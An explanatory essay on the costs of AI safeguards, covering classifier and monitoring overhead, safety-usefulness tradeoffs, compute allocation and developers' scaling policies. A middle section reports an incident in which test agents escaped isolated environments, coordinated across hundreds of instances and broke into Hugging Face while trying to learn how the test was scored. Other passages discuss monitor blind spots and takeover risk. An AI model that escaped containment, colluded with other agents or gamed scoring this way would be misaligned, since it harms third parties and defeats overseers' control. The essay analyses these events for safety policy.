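Suppose an organisation saves $5m by putting off a safeguard for a year. It gains from waiting only if the safeguard would have prevented less than $5m in expected losses that year. If the safeguard would have prevented $2m, for example, the organisation gains $3m, which it can spend on protecting people in some other way, but if it would have prevented $10m, the organisation loses $5m.

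Whether it makes sense to wait can change from one year to the next. If the safeguard's price keeps halving, each extra year of waiting saves less than the one before, while the yearly danger stays the same. The table adds the price to the expected losses during the wait, ignoring interest.

| When the organisation buys | Price | Total cost if the yearly expected loss is $2m | Total cost if it is $10m |
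|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| After one year | $5m | $7m | $15m |
| After two years | $2.5m | $6.5m | $22.5m |
| After three years | $1.25m | $7.25m | $31.25m |

For the smaller danger, the best plan is to wait two years and then buy the safeguard. A manager who waits a third year because waiting was right the first two times is making a mistake, even though the price is still falling. An organisation can avoid this by writing down at the start what it is waiting for and when it will decide again.

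Waiting can also bring better information. The NRC's staff dropped their proposal for filtered vents after two more years of modelling showed that plants could prevent many releases without them. If British Rail had bought its full train protection system at once, it would have had less reason to develop the cheaper one. The argument for waiting is strongest where technology is improving quickly, as it is for some AI safeguards.

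The case for waiting, however, depends on the price falling. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the $10m safeguard will drop to $5m, the average saving from waiting is about $1.7m, which is less than even the smaller expected loss of $2m. The expected loss is often harder to estimate than the price. For a $10bn disaster, an expected loss of $2m a year implies a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, and $10m a year implies 1 in 1,000. If the price does fall to $5m, waiting is worthwhile only at the lower chance.

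Delay made GM's ignition-switch fix more expensive. A stronger switch cost 90 cents on the production line, but each car built without one would later have to go to a dealer for repair. By June 2014, four months after the recall began, dealers had repaired almost 200,000 of about 2.6m cars.

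## What AI safeguards cost, and how developers choose among them

GM could price a stronger ignition switch to the cent. AI developers can rarely price a safeguard so clearly, because its main drawbacks are extra computing, delay and lost usefulness.

### Computing, refusals and delay

Computing is the easiest of these costs to measure. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested classifiers meant to stop users from tricking a model into giving harmful help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model itself. At that rate, a developer that spends $1bn a year running its models would need about $237m more. Anthropic had already lowered the figure by building the classifiers from a smaller model.

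The classifiers also blocked some harmless requests. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. At that rate, a service with 10m conversations a day would have 38,000 extra refusals daily. Nobody knows how much money each one costs the developer. One user may rephrase the question while another cancels a subscription, so the developer has to guess how much computing is justified to avoid a refusal.

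Both refusals of ordinary traffic and computing overhead have since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a version that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs one-fortieth as much computing as the paper's baseline classifier. That baseline was a newer design than the 2025 system, so dividing 23.7% by 40 would give the wrong overhead. But in the paper's comparison of four systems, including a copy of the older one, the new version needed the least computing and was the hardest to break. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give.

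Part of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap test, which reuses numbers the model produces anyway while writing its answer, looks at everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier:

*compute overhead = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the expensive check*

If a cheap check adds 1% to the cost of every exchange, and an expensive one adds 25% to the cost of the 4% of exchanges that reach the second stage, the total overhead is 2%. In separate research, Anthropic found that using a small model as a filter added about 25% to running costs, whereas a check that reused the main model's calculations needed only about one extra layer of computing. The weakness of a two-stage system is that the expensive check never examines anything the cheap one misses.

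Monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can take more computing. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its new monitoring had an overhead of roughly 20%. This system also starts with a check that uses little computing, but its later stages review an agent's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. The 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it were a quarter, the overhead would be 5% of the total.

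Monitoring takes staff time too. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are paged for the most serious alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm can therefore wake an engineer and delay an experiment. These delays may cost a developer more than the computing does, although they don't appear on any invoice.

### Buying the most safety for a given sacrifice

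One way to compare all these costs is to measure how much each safeguard slows the developer down. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sometimes does this in its safety-usefulness model. Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the safeguards that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. The developer is ranking safeguards under a fixed budget, measured in usefulness instead of money.

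Imagine a developer that will accept a 10% slowdown and has three safeguards to choose from.

| Safeguard | Slowdown | Incidents prevented | Incidents prevented per 1% of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests | 2% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Monitoring of agents | 6% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Second model that reviews every action | 20% | 5 | 0.25 |

The developer adopts the filter and the monitoring, which together prevent six incidents. To add the reviewing model, it would have to accept a 28% slowdown. If researchers cut the slowdown from the review from 20% to 2%, all three safeguards would fit within the original 10% limit and prevent 11 incidents. In the model, a developer becomes safer either by accepting a larger slowdown or by getting more safety from the slowdown it already accepts. Reducing the slowdown from an existing safeguard can therefore be as valuable as inventing a new one.

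Redwood's author thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. One takes the risks as seriously as any safety researcher but feels unable to slow down, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and letting it catch up would be disastrous. The other cares less but will make concessions up to some limit, for instance to valuable employees who might quit. If those employees understand the risks and can choose the concessions, they will ask for the ones that add the most safety relative to the burden they place on the developer.

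The author says the model stops working when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. The developer then tries to satisfy them, which may have little to do with reducing risk. If its staff have strong opinions but haven't thought much about the subject, it will adopt the cheapest measures that calm them. Outside assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their audience. Regulators have to name safeguards in advance, choose ones that outsiders can verify, and expect companies to lobby for changes. As a result, a safeguard that is easy to explain and check can be chosen over a better one, and some of the effort may go into safety theatre, meaning measures that only look protective.

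Suppose the developer in the example could also obtain a certificate that would impress everyone but slow the developer by 6% and prevent no incidents. If it chose the certificate instead of the monitoring, its safety measures would still slow it by 8% in total, but they would prevent three incidents instead of six.

A law that capped the total risk a developer could impose would avoid this problem, because the developer could meet the cap in the least burdensome way it knew. The author doubts that any government will pass such a law. He expects AI companies to impose roughly a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a limit.

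The author is right that pressure from outsiders can waste effort, but it is an advantage if outsiders can easily check a safeguard. Managers at GM agreed to plans that nobody carried out, and an AI company could likewise agree to a safeguard that only its own staff understand, then never implement it. Redwood's author accepts a version of this point, and favours techniques that would still work at a company that was not very sincere about them. He also worries that years of looking at the problem from the companies' side have made him think too much about cheap measures and too little about how to get big changes.

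### Spending heavily on a few actions

A safeguard that is too expensive to use everywhere may be affordable in a few places. The blog post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* argues that a developer could spend 100 times the normal amount on the 0.1% of actions that might lead to catastrophe:

*average cost per action = 99.9% × 1 + 0.1% × 100 ≈ 1.1*

The overhead is about 10%, less than half that of the 2025 classifiers. The extra money could pay for repeated checks, or for a special model that its makers had vetted more thoroughly. The overhead depends heavily on the share of actions that need this treatment, and would be 99% if that share were 1% instead of 0.1%.

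It is hard to know which actions those are. Some are obvious, since moving a large company's main database clearly matters more than moving a copy on someone's laptop. But a program that sorts millions of actions will produce many false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the program flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones. The overhead is then about 108%, and 100 dangerous actions still get only the ordinary treatment. To keep the overhead near 10%, the program could flag no more than about one harmless action in 10,000.

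The post's other suggestion avoids much of the sorting. A company can arrange its work so that anything critical has to pass through a tightly controlled checkpoint, just as most firms let only a few trusted people use the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. The developer can then treat everything at the checkpoint as dangerous. This approach seems more promising, but it offers no protection if there is a way around the checkpoint.

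The author concedes that risk might be spread too widely for either method to work, but does not expect this. An action can also look harmless by itself and become dangerous when combined with others.

### The Hugging Face incident

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it ranked as riskiest. This was mainly its staff's use of its most advanced models and its leading reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to OpenAI's August post on pacing, this work combined advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

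The incident began in tests that OpenAI wasn't monitoring in this way. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments with reduced safeguards. In July, agents escaped these environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained limited internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

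METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents were trying to get past a check on how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's scoring program had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

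OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some of the safeguards. It wanted to know what the models could do at their most capable, and a classifier that blocked hacking would have hidden this. But this does not explain the missing monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff can leave a model's score unchanged. OpenAI's accounts of what it did monitor also differ slightly. The post on pacing lists leading training runs among the priorities, while the technical report says monitoring focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads".

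OpenAI's published explanation is about risk, and any claim that the company left the tests unmonitored to save computing power would be a guess. METR examined the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes.

Ranking these tests below other work made some sense, because the agents in them were supposed to have no access to anything important. But that reasoning depended on the isolation holding. The tests measured how good a model was at breaking software, so a model that did well was also more likely to be able to break out.

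The ranking also treated each run as separate. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own task to find information useful to the others, and together the agents got further than any could have alone.

Agents that share discoveries can be far more likely to escape than agents that work separately. Suppose an escape takes five discoveries and each agent has a 1-in-10 chance of making each one. A single agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making all five, so if 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1.2%. If they share what they find, the group will almost certainly make all five discoveries and escape. An analyst who assessed each run separately would see only 1,200 tiny risks and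 miss the effect of sharing, much as an engineer who ignores common-cause failure wrongly treats layers of protection as independent.

More monitoring might not have been enough, because OpenAI had other warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet, which it should not have been able to do. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its security tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others.

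OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it already knew about the incident. Someone would also have had to stop the tests in response to the alert, which nobody did in response to the one on 27 June. The new rule that staff must pause the work unless they can show an alert is false may matter as much as the monitoring, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

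A much cheaper safeguard might have helped too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for commercial products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Instructions need hardly any computing. They might change a model's scores, but OpenAI could have measured that by running some of the tests with and without them.

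### What the incident cost OpenAI

The main downside of OpenAI's response was delayed research. Right after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and it had moved staff onto security and safety work. OpenAI described the cost as significant but gave no total.

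Outside experts estimate that OpenAI used between $4m and $15m of computing to investigate the attack, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, an article in Fortune (Forlini, 2026). METR used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The delays probably cost far more than either, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Some of the delay caused by the pause would have happened even without the incident. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

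The cost of the investigation alone would have paid for a good deal of monitoring. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computing, $4m would pay to monitor $20m of computing, and $15m would pay to monitor $75m. OpenAI hasn't published what the ExploitGym tests cost, so this doesn't prove that monitoring them would have saved money, and the calculation benefits from hindsight. But it also leaves out the delays and what the attack cost Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

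OpenAI still concentrates its monitoring on some projects, but it now chooses them by different criteria. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it covers any use with tools. Staff no longer have to judge which of these projects are dangerous, only whether the model has tools and how capable it is. The new rule covers far more harmless work than the old ranking did, which is presumably why it is expensive, but it is much harder to get wrong.

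### Who should give up the computing

The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost of its monitoring on to customers. But if a developer has a limited supply of chips, any extra computing for safety has to be taken from another use. Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* whether it should be taken from serving customers or from capability research, the work of building more powerful models.

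Gan imagines an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. A developer starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. On this path, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%. Gan did not estimate that figure but took it as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator then moves computing into safety research to lower this risk, but customers may lose no more than about two months' worth of service.

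Taking computing from customers for safety work reduces their service immediately, while taking it from capability research affects them later, by delaying both better models and the release of chips when the research is finished. The best choice therefore depends on how much of the computing could serve customers at the end of the period. If it is more than 63.5%, finishing the research early is valuable, and the extra safety computing should come from customer service. If it is less, some should come from capability research too.

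| Allocation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers provide the computing | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers provide it, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research provides it | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The last row shows the best fixed allocation if customers can't use any of the chips that research frees. That allocation delays the most advanced models by a little over a month.

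The timing of safety work matters more than the source of the computing it uses. Using computing for safety early works better because safety knowledge reduces every later danger, and because computing taken from customers is worth least at the start, when models are weaker. Waiting can be right for a safeguard whose price is falling, but research that improves all later safeguards loses value with every month of delay. With finer adjustments over time, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

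Gan also finds that if capability research takes more than about 64% of the computing, the extra computing for safety should come from that research, however much computing customers could use later, because slightly slowing a very large research programme causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may be above this threshold, since at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and the company's own everyday use, so the research share could be below 64%. OpenAI's share was above the threshold in 2024, at about three-quarters, and below it in 2025, at about half.

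The answer also depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If it loses value faster than Gan's main case assumes, capability research should contribute in every case, and if it loses value more slowly, customers should provide everything, even when they couldn't use the freed chips. Gan calls this assumption a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer would need to know than for deciding what the developer should do.

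Developers don't yet keep the records they would need. Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool, and it estimated safety's share of its research computing, about 6%, by labelling one week's work as well as it could. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so it can be hard to say which budget it belongs to. Real developers compete, but Gan's model includes only one developer and represents competition only by requiring that no advance in capability miss a deadline by more than 12 months.

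## How competition enters AI developers' safety policies

A developer that slows down for safety may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival. It then bears all the losses from its caution, while the danger comes from the rival instead. Several developers have allowed for this in their safety policies, and in February 2026 this concern was Anthropic's main reason for dropping a promise to pause.

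### Pausing alone and pausing together

Suppose that five developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that pausing would cost each of them $50bn. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk falls by 2 points, at a cost of $25bn per point. But if rivals take over 90% of the work it stops doing, and the work is just as dangerous when they do it, the risk falls by only 0.2 points.

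| Who pauses | Total cost | Fall in risk | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, and rivals carry on as before | $50bn | 2 points | $25bn |
| One developer, and rivals take up 90% of its work | $50bn | 0.2 points | $250bn |
| All five developers | $250bn | 10 points | $25bn |

A joint pause would probably cost less than the table shows, because part of the $50bn is business lost to rivals, and developers would not lose that business if their rivals paused too.

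For shareholders in a developer worth $1tn, each percentage point of risk is again an expected loss of $10bn. Pausing alone costs them $50bn and reduces their expected loss by at most $20bn, or by $2bn if rivals take up the work. If all five developers pause, each one's shareholders still lose $50bn but reduce their expected loss by $100bn. All five would gain from an agreement, but each would do $30bn better by carrying on while the other four paused. Economists call this a collective action problem, and an unenforceable promise does not solve it.

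For the public, even the lone pause looks cheap. At Charles Jones's value, removing one point of extinction risk is worth about $34tn to Americans, over a hundred times the $250bn in the table. Rivals would have to take up more than 99.9% of the work before the pause stopped being worth $50bn. A high cost per point is therefore a poor public argument against pausing alone. A better one is that the work might be more dangerous in rivals' hands:

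*fall in risk = developer's own risk × (1 − share taken up × rivals' relative danger)*

If rivals take up 90% of the work and their work is 1.5 times as dangerous, the pause reduces risk by 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 1.5), or −0.7 points. The pause therefore raises risk by 0.7 points, and no value of life can make it worthwhile. If rivals take up 90% of the work, a pause raises risk once their work is more than about 11% more dangerous. Nobody has measured the share rivals would take up or how much more dangerous their work would be, and the share surely depends on the length of the pause. Few customers would change supplier over a six-week delay, but many would over a two-year delay.

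Rivals' behaviour also affects the usefulness of some safeguards more than others. A classifier that stops a model from helping someone make a weapon achieves little if that person can get the same help from a competitor's model. But a developer's monitoring of its own agents is useful even if its rivals are careless. OpenAI's agents would have done Hugging Face just as much harm if no other company had monitored its agents either.

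### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise.

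Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the formula's terms, Anthropic expects rivals' relative danger to be above 1. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

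Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it released version 3.0. Governments had moved slowly, and the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible", and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

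Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put a required safeguard in place. If a safeguard is impossible, a developer has good reason not to promise it, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, which was meant for that situation. Only the argument about rivals gives a reason to carry on without the safeguard, so the justification for the change depends on whether that argument is right.

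Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For lower levels of danger, such as AI helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. The two differ at the highest level, where AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither the best-resourced states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves.

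Anthropic promises on its own to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that outsiders review. These promises are mostly to carry out activities, while the recommendations for the industry call for results. Anthropic could therefore do everything on its list and still be unable to show that its models were safe.

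### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. "Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
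| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

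The appendix doesn't cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case Anthropic used to justify the change. In such a race, Anthropic is free to continue or to pause, though it wouldn't need a policy to be allowed to pause. It made this freedom to pause clearer in an April update (Anthropic, 2026), and it has written that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out.

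The second commitment is also easy to escape, because it requires evidence about every competitor. If three of Anthropic's four rivals were careful and one was not, the commitment would not apply, even though Anthropic and the three careful rivals accounted for 8 of the 10 points of risk. A secretive rival could also prevent the commitment from applying, since Anthropic might never get strong evidence about that rival's safeguards.

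The first commitment may matter soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. The threshold can be met when AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what its current models had done. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Any duty to delay would still depend on clear evidence that no competitor was close, which will be hard to find while several companies are training models of similar ability.

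### Marginal risk

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the unavoidable risks from others.

This reasoning is sometimes plainly correct. For example, a chatbot protects nobody by refusing to repeat information available in any library. But every developer can use this reasoning at once. In the example of five developers, each can point out that 8 of the 10 points of risk would exist without its own model. All five would be right, and the risk would still be 10 points. The background risk also rises with each release, so a model that would have been alarming a year ago can seem to add little risk today.

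Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the argument. If it decides that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Normally it needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The extra approval makes it harder for managers under commercial pressure to use the argument as an excuse, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

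OpenAI had a similar provision in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they were.

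The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has kept to it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival's safeguards are poor. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would decide whether it had met that condition. Other developers with the same provision could then weaken their safeguards too, and still correctly report that they were stricter than the worst company in the market.

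On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was responding to the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking ability of its Astra model, not to anything a competitor had done. It also accepted the cost of its new monitoring without making this conditional on rivals doing the same.

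Google DeepMind was less specific about competitors. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It added that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did. This gave it more freedom than OpenAI had under its clause, because it did not have to show that a rival had released something dangerous before departing from the plan.

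In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta built a comparison with other models into its definition of danger. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes and Meta could not reduce the risk. On a plain reading, a model that gave an attacker no more help than a competitor's existing model would not uniquely enable anything. Meta would then not need a separate exception for careless competitors, because their releases would already have changed which Meta models counted as critical.

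### Where the policies mention cost

Developers rarely refer to their own costs in these policies. Anthropic does so most openly in the third commitment in its appendix, which requires it to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it can do so at similar or lower effort or cost. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had adopted its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs", but warned that this might not be true of stricter ones. It gave no figure for an unreasonable cost. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that safety goals can require sacrifices and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is one reason it publishes its goals.

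Elsewhere, readers have to infer that cost matters. Anthropic argues for dropping the pause by citing danger to the world, without mentioning lost sales, and OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are also about risk. But the commercial pressure is obvious. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7tn will go into expanding AI over five years, and reports that developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment.

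A company that fears careless rivals and one that fears losing customers will usually both want to keep going, so the two motives are hard to separate. They favour different decisions when a developer is far ahead. No rival could then take up its work quickly, so a pause would reduce risk, and the main argument against pausing would be the lost revenue. Anthropic has promised to delay in that case, which is evidence that its argument about rivals is more than an excuse. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic decided when the company was ahead.

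### Is a commitment that can be changed worth having?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself.

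Karnofsky also argues that fixed requirements created the wrong incentives and led to a lot of work that achieved little. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of tests every three months, and staff found that this made them put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. One round finished three days late because staff took time to improve it, and the delay counted as a breach. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if a company committed to a list of security controls years in advance. It might then have to spend $100m on a control that no longer addressed the main threat, when a newer one costing $10m would have reduced risk more.

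Critics reply that a commitment is not real if a company revises it whenever it becomes inconvenient, and they can find support in the same history. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. After the change, it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider, or any insider whom a state had compromised.

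Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's protections, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. That may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the month it first had to meet it, and outsiders could not tell whether it was sincerely correcting the standard or acting for its own convenience.

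A promise to pause also does less to ease competitive pressure if developers can revise it. A developer that believed its rivals would revise their promises as soon as pausing became expensive would have no reason to keep its own. Karnofsky's point that pausing alone might make things worse still counts against an unconditional promise. A promise to pause if others do avoids that problem, and Anthropic's appendix goes some way towards one. But such a promise can reassure rivals only if they can check whether its conditions apply, and Anthropic relies on its own judgement of that.

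### The November statement

The dispute became more public when Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. On 18 November 2026, the day before the sale, a coalition led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, and that the share sale raised over $81bn and valued Anthropic at $1.5tn.

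The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is fair with regard to the pause. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, since the company announced the new version, explained what it had given up and keeps a public list of changes. The statement also doesn't address the argument that pausing alone, while rivals continue, would leave the world less safe.

Twelve days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the charge of racing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the company's "Race to the Top" means making careful practices attractive enough for rivals to copy, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He said he had asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and that those companies often then became more interested in the same practices. If he is right, a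 safeguard adopted by one developer can also lower the risk from others. In the example, if a $50bn safeguard removed 2 points of a developer's own risk and led rivals to remove another 2 points at their own expense, the first developer would pay $12.5bn per point instead of $25bn.

Amodei admitted that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this admission undermines the strategy. He argues that Anthropic's progress encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safeguards, and that even Anthropic's safeguards are badly inadequate, so copying them would do little to offset the extra speed. The disagreement depends on how much a leader's safeguards spread and how much its progress speeds up other developers, and nobody has measured either.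 The recruitment stories are evidence only about the spread of safeguards, and they come from Anthropic, whose strategy is in question.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. As a current example, he wrote in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) put the delay at six weeks, with a possible extension in January.

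No fixed promise forced Anthropic to delay, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without one. But rivals could take over little of the work in six weeks, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if caution meant falling a year behind. Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. According to CyberScoop, he also suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. He would prefer a new law letting a federal body decide when training should pause, so that no developer would have to pause alone.

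## Rules that limit what cost can decide

Amodei proposes a law that would let a federal body decide when AI training should pause. This would take one decision about cost away from developers. Other rules similarly limit companies' decisions about safeguards in general by setting a level of risk, naming the safeguards, reserving resources for safety or making companies pay for the harm they cause. A few only change how a company deals with unknown numbers.

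### A ceiling on total risk

Under a risk ceiling, a regulator sets the highest risk it will accept, and an organisation must stay below that level whatever the cost. The organisation can still choose the cheapest way to comply, but it can't stop when its safety budget runs out. It also has to account for safeguards that overlap or fail together, because the ceiling applies to the risk that remains with all of them in place.

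The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of limiting each leading American developer to a 1% existential risk per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The Project compares this with the FAA's limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is nearly 14,000 times as high, and the loss would be far worse. The Project thinks even the 1% limit might be extremely hard to meet while AI is rapidly improving itself.

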